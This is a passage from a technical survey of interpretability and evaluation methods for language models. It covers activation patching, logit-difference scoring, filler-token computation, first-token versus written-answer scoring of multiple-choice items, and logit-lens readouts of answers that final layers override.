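Patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the original values were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If a later component needs two inputs, such as both numbers in a sum, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one doesn't change it.

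Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Patching between "27 + 15 = " and "27 + 16 = " would not reveal a component that makes the model answer with a number, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

### Why the choice of score matters

Two guides from 2023 and 2024 argued for scoring patches by logit difference. Accuracy changes only when a patch pushes the answer across a threshold, and probabilities respond unevenly to changes in the logits. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching* shows that this can hide components that work against the correct answer.

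GPT-2 small has two such components in the task with John and Mary. Both are attention heads, parts of a layer that move information between positions, and both lower the score of the correct name. After the study corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, the model gave the originally correct name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The study counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the study detected both heads when it measured the logit difference but missed this one when it measured probability.

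The problem got worse when the study used a stronger corruption, replacing all the names with unrelated ones. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability score could not detect either head, but the logit difference still could.

More recent work questions whether any of these scores reliably identifies the right components. Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour of the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They replaced the signals outside each circuit with values from other prompts and used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's output distribution was from the full model's. They then tested each circuit on 100 new prompts. In most tasks, they counted how often the circuit gave the same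 answer as the full model.

For circuits found by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Such reversals also occurred with logit differences and probability differences. Among edited versions of a published circuit for comparing years, the share of reversals rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the replacement values were zeros instead of values from other prompts.

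Geng and colleagues give evidence that a score can make a researcher choose the worse of two existing circuits, but they do not show that each score leads a search to a different circuit. The prompts matter too, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which different corrupted prompts for the same task led to different circuits.

### Intermediate values behind filler tokens

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured internal values and final answers in models that wrote no reasoning. They gave two large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They inserted filler, such as a row of dots or a counting sequence, between the question and the answer. The filler adds no information about the question, but at each filler position the model computes a hidden state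 that can depend on the question.

Filler often improved the answers. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums with one recalled fact, such as a person's age at death plus a given number. It rose from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two atomic numbers. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model computes its states at those tokens without having seen the question.

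Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer of each filler position to see what it contained. They kept only the number tokens and counted how often the top one was exactly the value they were looking for. When the models added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

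A number can also rank high in such a readout because it ranks high for every question. Brauer and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's average probability across all questions when they ranked the tokens for each question, for the same reason that one subtracts the margin on a content-free prompt. When the filler was itself a counting sequence, however, the subtraction also suppressed numbers that belonged to the calculation. In one condition, a second language model identified both addends from the list in 79.1% of cases with the subtraction and 90.6% without it.

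They also checked each question's values against the list from a different question. In the equation task, the value the question asked for was among the top five numbers in 94.8% of cases with the question's own list and in 1.3% with the other question's list. The readout therefore contained information about the particular question, not just a general preference for certain numbers.

A decodable value may not affect the answer, so the study also used a form of activation patching. A model caches keys and values for each position, and later positions read them through attention. Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on a donor question and a target question, then copied the donor's cache into the target's run at the filler positions only. If the target's answer depends on the filler, this should shift it towards the donor's answer.

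The test on sums with one recalled fact used 500 pairs of questions with the same given number and different facts. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the output became the donor's answer in 13% of cases. In the test on equations, which used 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the output in 34.7% of these pairs, but the new output was the donor's answer in only 6.4% of all pairs.

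The ranks show that the filler has a large and specific effect. The swap rate alone would suggest that the filler usually has little influence on the answer, because greedy decoding emits only the token at rank 1.

Brauer and colleagues then copied selected filler positions between pairs of problems that asked for the sum of two atomic numbers and differed only in the first number. Copying all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number had appeared in the lens moved it up 65. Copying the other 41 moved it up 12 and never produced a full swap.

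A transplant could work by carrying over a copy of the question instead of a computed value. The equation task gives some evidence against this. The number supplied in the prompt was in the lens's top five in only 22% of cases, far less often than the value the model had to compute from it. A copy could still be present in a form that the lens does not decode.

The table covers sums of two atomic numbers with ten dots of filler, and is based on the ranked lists of number tokens from the filler positions. The wrong answers show that a model that outputs a wrong answer has not necessarily computed the correct one.

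| Found in the readout | DeepSeek V3, answer correct | DeepSeek V3, answer wrong | Kimi K2, answer correct | Kimi K2, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both addends in the top two | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Sum in the top two | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| Sum in the top ten | 54.1% | 15.3% | 46.4% | 14.0% |

When the models answered wrongly, the lens almost never found the sum. The addends were easier to find than when the models answered correctly, because the sum no longer displaced them from the top two places. The models had usually recalled both atomic numbers but failed to add them. The lens may have missed sums stored in another form, but it found sums far more often when the models answered correctly.

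Other failures began earlier. When DeepSeek V3 was asked for the last letter of a capital city's name, the top two words in its readout included the city in 58.3% of correct cases and 47.9% of wrong ones. In some of the wrong cases, the model had apparently not recalled the city.

### Loss at chance

A researcher can also look for a partly computed answer in the output distribution. A model that writes the wrong answer may still give the correct one more probability than it would by chance.

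Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They fine-tuned four models on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of the 693 such chains, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models how to combine the facts. The test used the other 243, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

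All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct answers. Throughout training, this loss was nearly identical to the loss after randomly reassigning the answers among the questions.

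This comparison is closely related to a margin. Let $y_i$ be the correct answer to question $x_i$ and $y_{\pi(i)}$ the answer that the shuffle assigns to it. If the loss sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, then

$$L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p(y_{\pi(i)} \mid x_i)\right]$$

The right side is the average sequence margin when the foil is another question's answer. Every foil is a city, and each answer appears once as the correct answer and once as the foil, so a fixed preference for a particular city cancels out. A gap near zero means that, on average, the model gave the correct city about the same log-probability as a city from another question.

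Chance accuracy alone would not show that a model has no information about the correct answer. Suppose there are 100 possible cities, and a model always assigns 30% probability to a wrong city and 20% to the correct one. Greedy decoding would never output the correct city, but the loss would be only 1.6, far below the 4.6 from assigning all 100 cities equal probability. A loss at chance rules out this kind of consistent near miss.

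The average margin could be near zero only because positive margins on some questions cancel negative ones on others. The loss also measures only the final output, so an earlier hidden state might still represent Hay. Balesni and colleagues also trained one of Llama's middle layers to make the spouse's name readable through the logit lens, but the model still could not combine the facts. In another experiment, they trained the first fact into earlier layers than the second so that the model could look them up in the right order. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

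The negative result applies to pairs of invented facts that the models learned separately. The models combined facts without writing out the intermediate step when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was real and came from their original training, as in "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?", where the only invented fact was that Kevin prefers Python.

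## When a token outside the comparison is generated

Many evaluations score only the answers that a question allows. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher compares the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the answer position and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. This method always returns a letter, even when the model would generate "Sure" or "I apologize". The earlier comparison of 42 with 41 likewise missed the token "The".

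Researchers often rescale the options' probabilities so that they sum to 1. If $O$ is the set of the options' first tokens, the rescaled score of option $a$ is

$$q_a = \frac{p_a}{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{o \in O} p_o$$

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) calls $\mu$ the option mass. Suppose "C" has a probability of 0.006 and the other three letters have a combined probability of 0.004. After rescaling, "C" scores 60%, although the model will begin with something other than one of the four letters 99% of the time.

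The option mass also limits what greedy decoding can emit. With $K$ options that begin with different tokens, the most probable option has probability at least $\mu/K$, and no token outside the options can have more than $1-\mu$. Greedy decoding must therefore emit an option if $\mu > K/(K+1)$, which is 0.8 for four options. Otherwise, a researcher has to check whether the top token is an option. Guo and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B ranked an option first on six of 64 prompts even though the options together had less than half of the probability.

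### First tokens and written answers in 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often restricted scoring and the written answer disagree. They tested three Llama 2 chat models, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They used questions from MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders.

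They fine-tuned a classifier on hand-labelled responses to find the chosen option in the text. It was right on 99% of the test responses, compared with 55% for a simple search for an option letter. With the simple search, many apparent disagreements would have been parser errors.

On the survey questions, the two measures disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement. The 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 51.4% of the questions, often with an opening such as "I apologize". The restricted score included the option "Refused", but that option's letter does not capture a refusal written as a sentence.

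The wording of the instruction also affected the number of mismatches. Telling the models to start with a single letter produced fewer mismatches than only telling them to select an option, except in one Mistral model. Showing an example of the format, ending in "Answer: C", produced more mismatches than the single-letter instruction in five of the six models. With that example, C had the highest restricted score in Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly, so the example had raised the score of "C" without having the same effect on what the model wrote.

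Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, then asked which measure is more stable when the question changes slightly. They tested four models on MMLU, three from the earlier study and Gemma-7B. The table combines the MMLU results of both papers.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% (43.1% in *Look at the Text*) |
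| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

First-token and text accuracy can be similar even when the two answers often differ. For the first Mistral model, the accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but the answers differ on 15.1% of the questions. On some of these questions only the first-token answer was right, on about as many only the text answer was right, and on the rest both were wrong.

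The written answers were more accurate in all seven models, so restricted scoring made the models look weaker than they were. But it can also make a model look stronger when the model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions in the "moral scenarios" category, so its written answers scored zero, while restricted scoring still returned a letter for every question and marked some of them correct.

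Part of the gap comes from which token is scored. *Look at the Text* notes that Llama 2 always began its response with a space token and that Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" first. Scoring the letters at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the choices slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than the written answers.

To measure stability, the study reordered the options and computed the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if a model always makes the same choice. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 when the answer was taken from the first token and 0.68 when it was taken from the text. For Mistral, it was 0.52 with either method. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know") changed the first-token answer on nearly 70% of the questions in the worst case.

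Both papers recommend reading the written answer rather than relying on first-token scores alone. The evidence is strong for Gemma and the smaller Llama 2 models, which rarely began their answers with a letter. It is much weaker for Mistral, where first-token scores and written answers were about equally accurate and stable. Neither paper tested the probability of a whole answer, which *My Answer is C* lists as a question for later work.

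### Newer models and evaluation software

How often a model begins its answer with a valid option label varies a great deal between models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models, letting each choose its first token from the whole vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B began with a valid label on only 9.5% of MMLU questions and Phi-4 on 10.7%, while Qwen-2-7B did so on 85.9%.

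On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B began its output with a valid label 2.4% of the time. Restricted scoring nevertheless identified the correct answer on 97.1% of the questions. On most questions, the model's top token was not a label, but the correct label still ranked above the other labels.

Cappelletti and colleagues also describe a case where the first token is a valid label but doesn't express a choice. A model might write "A possible answer could be C", in which the "A" is an article. Text graders can also mistake the article for an answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a grader that accepts the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid option letter, so it would record the answer here as A.

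Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3 models prompts containing a short note, followed by a multiple-choice question with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Each prompt then asked how many of 100 readers who see only the note would answer the question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On Qwen3-4B, an answer letter was the top token on 118 of 120 prompts, and the median option mass of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$.

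In one example, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The model had answered both questions in order, but the evaluation scored the numbers at the position where the model wrote the letter. When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted question's instruction, all three Qwen3 models in this test no longer began their answers with a letter.

The rescaled scores contained almost no information about whether a reader was correct, although they still looked like forecasts. Guo and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a case with a correct reader gets a higher score than a case with an incorrect reader. The three models averaged 0.49, and chance is 0.5.

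A tiny option mass doesn't always have this effect. The software library lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by showing it a possible answer, offering "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reading the probability of "True". On trivia questions, the Qwen3 models nearly always began their replies with "(A" or "(B" instead. The library's score distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at about chance level, with an AUC of 0.47. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.86, even though the two words together had a median probability of at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ on each model. A researcher who finds a low option mass should therefore test the ranking against known outcomes before trusting or discarding it.

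In the software that Guo and colleagues inspected, configuration files determine whether an evaluation uses probabilities or generated text. AlpacaEval, which compares models' responses, uses log-probabilities in 12 of its 44 judge configurations. In lm-evaluation-harness, 8,412 tasks score a fixed set of answers, while in others a language model grades a written answer. Two results under the same benchmark name may therefore come from different measures.

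Evaluations that generate text can still misread the output. OpenCompass, another evaluation package, has 131 configurations in which a language model grades answers. In 27 of these, the prompt quotes a lettered question, and the parser takes the first capital A or B in the reply as the verdict, with A meaning correct and B incorrect. If the grading model answers the quoted question with A or B instead of grading the answer it was given, the parser records that letter as the verdict.

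Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. They reordered the options of the same questions so that the correct answer's letter either matched the wrong verdict or was C or D. The judge gave the wrong verdict on 44 of 500 calls when the letter matched and on one when it was C or D.

Researchers can make these comparisons only when they have access to the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, whereas Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 offered no equivalent. The detailed results for 2025 and 2026 come from open-weights models, mostly small ones, so they do not establish how often the mismatch occurs in the largest commercial systems.

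### Several wordings of one answer

A token outside the comparison may also be another way to write the correct answer. If a model can answer 27 + 15 with "42", "forty-two" or "Forty-two", these forms split the probability of the correct answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem surface-form competition in 2021. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of that paper, generic strings can absorb the probability and leave the intended answers with small, unreliable scores.

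Suppose each wording is one token, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "32" | 32 | 0.30 |
| "42" | 42 | 0.24 |
| "Forty-two" | 42 | 0.16 |
| "forty-two" | 42 | 0.10 |

The pairwise margin of "42" over "32" is $\log(0.24/0.30) = -0.22$, so the foil appears to win. But the three correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.50. Adding the probabilities of an answer's wordings is called pooling. If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets of tokens for the correct answer and the foil, the pooled margin is

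$$M_{\text{pool}} = \log \sum_{s \in S_a} p_s - \log \sum_{s \in S_b} p_s$$

The pooled margin here is $\log(0.50/0.30) = +0.51$. The model gives 42 more total probability than 32, and sampling at temperature 1 would produce 42 half the time. Greedy decoding still writes "32", because it picks the single most probable token and doesn't add the probabilities of the three tokens for 42. A positive pooled margin can therefore occur with a wrong greedy answer even if the comparison includes every relevant token.

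Averaging the log-probabilities instead would again give rare wordings too much weight. The average for the three correct tokens is −1.85, compared with −1.20 for "32", so the correct answer would fall even further behind.

Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, used pooling in a contest where a system had to identify which of three statements matched an image. They added the probabilities of "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, and "TRUE", then did the same for "False". Their system labelled all three statements correctly for 949 of 1,000 images in the English test. They did not compare pooled with unpooled scores, so the result does not show how much pooling contributed.

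Pooling the probabilities of different wordings is valid only if the wordings are mutually exclusive. A model that generates the token "4" may be writing "4" or "42". *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models choose, handles this by including the probability of stopping after the number. Similarly, if "forty" is a separate token, it can begin both "forty-two" and "forty-three", so a researcher has to score the complete answers.

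The correct answer and the foil also need comparable lists of spellings. Counting five spellings of the correct answer but only one of the foil would favour the correct answer. For longer answers, there may be too many paraphrases to list.

Lettered options largely avoid these problems by giving each answer one label, but the model then has to connect each label to its option's content. Guo and colleagues describe a 2023 test by Robinson and colleagues in which GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "A" for both orders of the same list, even though "A" stood for a different answer in each.

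### Different prompts for the two measures

Sometimes the score and the written answer disagree because they come from different prompts. To test a model's grammar, for example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", or show the model both sentences and ask which is grammatical. The model may be more likely to produce one sentence but choose the other when asked.

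Hu and Levy compared these approaches in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). According to the summary in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026), answers to questions about language differed systematically from direct probabilities, and the difference grew as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model may give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still choose the ungrammatical one when asked, since answering also requires it to process the question. Multiple-choice scoring mixes the two methods by asking a question in words and then reading a probability.

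Marklová and colleagues examined how much the prompt alone can change a direct probability. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems of up to 100 tokens about 1,089 animals or pairs of animals. They then used teacher forcing to score the same poems after other prompts. Some of these prompts asked for a poem in different words, and others presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion.

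Changing the prompt "Please write a poem about a hedgehog" to "I would like you to write a poem about a hedgehog" moved the probability of each token by 0.010 on average. Changing it to a request to rate the poem moved the probability by 0.034. Part of this difference came from how similar the first two prompts were. With four writing prompts and three rating or opinion prompts, the average shift between the two types was 1.8 times the shift between two writing prompts. This ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 across five models.

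The effect was largest near the beginning of the poem. In the first comparison, the curve fitted to the results falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth, as the poem makes up more of the context. An answer's first token comes right after the prompt, where the prompt has the most effect.

The two sets of probabilities were still highly correlated, at 0.97 to 0.98 for each combination of writing and rating prompts. The experiment by Marklová and colleagues shows that the stated task affects the probability of identical text. It doesn't test whether a model's ratings agree with its probabilities, because they never let the model produce a rating. To explain why a model with a positive margin wrote a wrong answer, a researcher has to measure the margin under the prompt that produced the answer.

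### When a forced prefix makes restricted scoring fair

A good argument for restricted scoring is that it separates a model's choice from its ability to follow a format. A model that has computed the correct answer, C, but begins its output with "Sure!" has a formatting problem. Pasa and colleagues also point out that restricted scoring never fails to parse and distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones.

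*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives some evidence that the first token often has little effect on whether a solution is correct. On a set of school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 3 in 10 million. When the model was forced to begin with these alternatives, its solutions were correct about as often. The base model produced fewer correct solutions when it began with less probable tokens.

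The defence assumes that the letters' scores reflect the model's choice at the scored position. A forced answer prefix can make this more likely. The researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is: ", and scores the next token. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later (2026)* uses the opening of a structured data field, `{"answer": "`, for the same purpose.

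In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, adding a prefix raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a valid label from 9.5% to 99.3%. Restricted accuracy, averaged over 14 benchmarks, also rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B's score on SciQ rose from 31.8% to 98.3%, so its low score without the prefix was a measurement failure. Asking the model to reply only with an option was less reliable. On one set of science questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the prefix raised it to 94.7%.

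A prefix does not always work:

- Phi-4's top token was a valid label on only 41.2% of MMLU questions even with the prefix.
- Gemma-7B's restricted accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.
- In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefix had a probability below 1 in 10,000 of replying with a valid number alone.

In many tokenizers, "A" and " A" are different tokens, and scoring the wrong one gives a tiny option mass. Guo and colleagues also tested a prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5. When they put a space before each number, the option mass on Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical.

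Adding a prefix makes restricted scoring a fair test of the model's choice if the top token after the prefix is usually one of the options, the options begin with different tokens, and the written answer used for comparison continues from the same prefix. If the model writes its answer without the prefix, the two measures again come from different prompts, and the number of correct answers lost because of format has to be measured separately.

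A model can choose poorly even when the test of its choice is fair. In the forecasting task, adding the prefix "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised the median option mass above 0.99 on all three Qwen3 models and the average AUC from 0.49 to 0.62. The forecasts then ranked the cases better than chance, but their average squared error was still slightly higher than that of always predicting 50%.

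A prefix also removes some behaviour that a user would see. It could show which letter Llama 2 7B picks on the moral scenarios when it has to give one, but a user who asked those questions without the prefix would still get a refusal.

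## When intermediate layers contain the answer and the final layer selects another

Sometimes a model writes a wrong answer because the final layer gives that answer a higher logit than the correct one. The final logit margin is then negative, which is consistent with the generated text. Any evidence that the model had computed the correct answer has to come from an earlier layer or a trained probe, and that evidence depends on the method used to read the model's activations.

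Suppose that after "27 + 15 = ", the logit lens at layer 20 gives "42" a logit of 9 and "41" a logit of 7, while the final layer gives them 9 and 10. The margin of "42" over "41" falls from +2 at layer 20 to −1 at the final layer, so greedy decoding can't output "42". Either the model had computed the answer by layer 20 and later layers overrode it, or it had not computed the answer at that layer despite the positive margin.

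*Overthinking the Truth* by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2024), an early study of this pattern, examined how models process false demonstrations, which are worked examples with wrong answers. Ruscio and Thompson cite it for the finding that late layers can override correct intermediate predictions. In the earlier Gemma-2 9B example, false sums in the prompt had a similar effect. Unlike an ordinary factual question, the prompts in both cases contained errors that could lead the model to answer wrongly.

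### Reading the answer to a factual question

Ruscio and Thompson used PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as a person's birthplace or a book's author. Each question has a list of accepted answers. In their main experiment, they tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions. The models answered 13.8% to 28.0% correctly. Ruscio and Thompson counted a question as a failure if the first token of the correct answer did not have the highest final logit among content tokens, which gave 358 to 426 failures per model.

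For each failure, the researchers looked for the correct token in the layers from 40% to 90% of the way through the network. A question about a birthplace may raise the score of every city, so they compared the correct token with up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question. They counted the correct token as "readable" if its highest score across these layers was higher than every decoy's highest score.

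They ran this test with the same three readers: the logit lens, the tuned reader, and the probe. The tuned reader is a mapping into the final layer's format, which they fitted without using any answers. They trained the probe on other questions to score correct tokens above decoys.

| Reader | Share of failures in which the correct token is readable (range over eight models) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
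| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Same probe, trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three readers agree | 9.8–16.0% |

A random guess among nine tokens would pass 11% of the time, so the probe with random labels is close to chance and the real probe is well above it. However, part of the real probe's lead may come from learning that some answers are correct more often than others. The control probe cannot learn this because its labels are picked at random from each question's candidates. Shuffling the correct answers among questions would be a stricter control because it would preserve how often each answer is correct.

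The lens and the tuned reader also often flag different failures as readable. Of the failures flagged by at least one of them, only 36% to 59% were flagged by both, depending on the model. A claim that the failure on a particular question is readable is therefore much weaker than a claim about the overall rate.

An answer may count as "readable" without ever having been the top token at any layer, because the test in the middle layers compares it with at most eight competitors, while the test at the final layer includes every content token.

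### A baseline and an item-specific term

Ruscio and Thompson then split the final margin into two parts. Let $h_i$ be the normalized final state for question $i$, $\bar h$ the average of these states over all 500 questions, and $\Delta h_i$ the difference between the two. Every logit is a dot product with the hidden state, so it splits the same way:

$$z_{i,v} = \langle \bar h,\, W_U[v] \rangle + \langle \Delta h_i,\, W_U[v] \rangle$$

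Subtracting the logit of the strongest competitor $b$ from that of the correct token $a$ gives

$$M_i = \underbrace{\langle \bar h,\, W_U[a] - W_U[b] \rangle}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\langle \Delta h_i,\, W_U[a] - W_U[b] \rangle}_{\text{item-specific}}$$

For example, suppose a person was born in Graz but the model answers "London". If the average state favours "London" by 3 and this question's deviation favours "Graz" by 2, the margin for "Graz" is −1. The question moved the model towards the correct answer, but not enough to offset the average state's 3-point lead for "London".

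This baseline resembles the fixed preference that a role swap measures, but it is an average over the test questions, so it would change with a different set. In the eight models, it favoured the wrong token in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures, by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 logits. The result was similar when Ruscio and Thompson averaged over the failures alone or over unrelated Wikipedia text. Some of this bias towards the wrong token is a selection effect, because the competitor is whichever token won, and a token with a high baseline is more likely to win.

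The baseline correlates with the logarithm of token frequency (0.44 to 0.57), so a rare name tends to start behind a common one. To test how much this matters, Ruscio and Thompson used the output matrix to build a direction that separates common tokens from rare ones, then removed that component from the final state. In Qwen2.5-3B, this improved the margin by 1.07 logits more than a random change of the same size. Frequency is therefore part of the handicap, but removing its component brought the correct token to the top in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures across the eight models, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for the random change.

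### Adding support for the correct answer

The logit of the correct token is the length of its row in the output matrix multiplied by the component of the hidden state that lies along that row. Ruscio and Thompson call this component the answer's support. With $u_a$ as the row scaled to length 1, the support is $\pi = \langle h, u_a \rangle$. They took the median support $T$ from questions the model had answered correctly and gave each failure the same amount:

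$$h' = h + (T - \pi)\,u_a$$

The correct token then ranked first among content tokens in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. Setting the competitor's support to its typical level in successes put the correct token first in 2.6% to 7.6% of failures.

The edit sometimes fails because output rows overlap. Suppose both rows have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5. Raising the answer's support from 6 to 9 adds 3 to its logit, but it also adds 1.5 to the competitor's. If the competitor started at 10, it is now at 11.5 and still wins. In general the competitor stays ahead if

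$$z_b + (T - \pi)\,\langle u_a, W_U[b] \rangle > T\,\lVert W_U[a] \rVert$$

This can be calculated before the edit. The inequality held for 7.3% to 16.4% of failures in the eight models, and none of those recovered, as the algebra requires.

The edit worked less well on five Qwen3 base models, especially the small ones:

| Qwen3 base model | Correct token first after the edit | Competitor certain to stay ahead | Full answer correct after the edit |
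|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.0% | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| 1.7B | 56.9% | 42.8% | 22.1% |
| 4B | 75.1% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| 8B | 73.2% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| 14B | 85.4% | 14.3% | 37.1% |

These recovery rates do not show that the models had the answers. The edit moves the state along the correct token's row, so making it requires already knowing the answer. It also works on failures in which no reader found the correct token. Pushing the state along a wrong token's row would raise that token's logit in the same way. The experiment shows that too little support at the readout is enough to explain most of these errors, but not why the support was low.

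Ruscio and Thompson paired failures that had similar final margins, so that the correct answer was readable with the logit lens in one failure but not in the other. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, although in three models the difference could be chance. This is evidence against the view that a readable answer is one the model had almost written, because such failures should be the easiest to repair.

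One possible reason is that the edit raises support to a fixed level, so an answer already near that level gains little. Suppose two failures both have margins of −2, but one has support of 8 and the other has support of 6. If the target is 9 and we ignore overlap and row length, the first gains 1 and still loses, while the second gains 3 and wins. Readable answers did start closer to the target. In the Qwen3 models, they also had more support than unreadable answers with similar margins, and their competitors were more often certain to stay ahead (50% against 20% in the 4B model). Ruscio and Thompson caution that the matching was approximate and does not establish that stronger competitors were the cause.

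With the edit applied only at the first step of generation, the eight models produced the correct first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the full correct answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Some first tokens also begin other names, and the edit has no direct effect on later steps. The edit still accounted for most of the correct answers. In the Qwen3 models, forcing a content token at the first step without the edit gave correct answers in only 1.5% to 5.0% of failures.

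Another experiment, which did not need the correct token's row, used questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format but not with another, such as "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Using activation patching, Ruscio and Thompson copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failing one. The correct token then ranked first in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the state came from a different question. The last quarter of the network could therefore often produce the answer when given a better state. In those cases the problem began in earlier layers, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that late layers discard a good answer. The experiment used only 18 to 45 pairs of runs per model, and only questions that the model could answer in some format.

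The earlier version of the study instead divided models into those limited by weak support for the answer and those limited by strong alternatives, and reported that adding support almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B. That version contained the double normalization described earlier. In the revision, the same kind of edit recovers 90.7% of that model's failures, and the authors have withdrawn the division. They also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so that error may not account for the whole difference. The earlier version's grader also counted empty answers as correct, and its patching experiment added up component outputs without running the network. Some comparisons in the revision remain provisional, including the matched pairs in the eight main models, because the code linked records by question text and some questions appear more than once. The Qwen3 runs used unique identifiers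 instead.

### Three explanations for wrong counts

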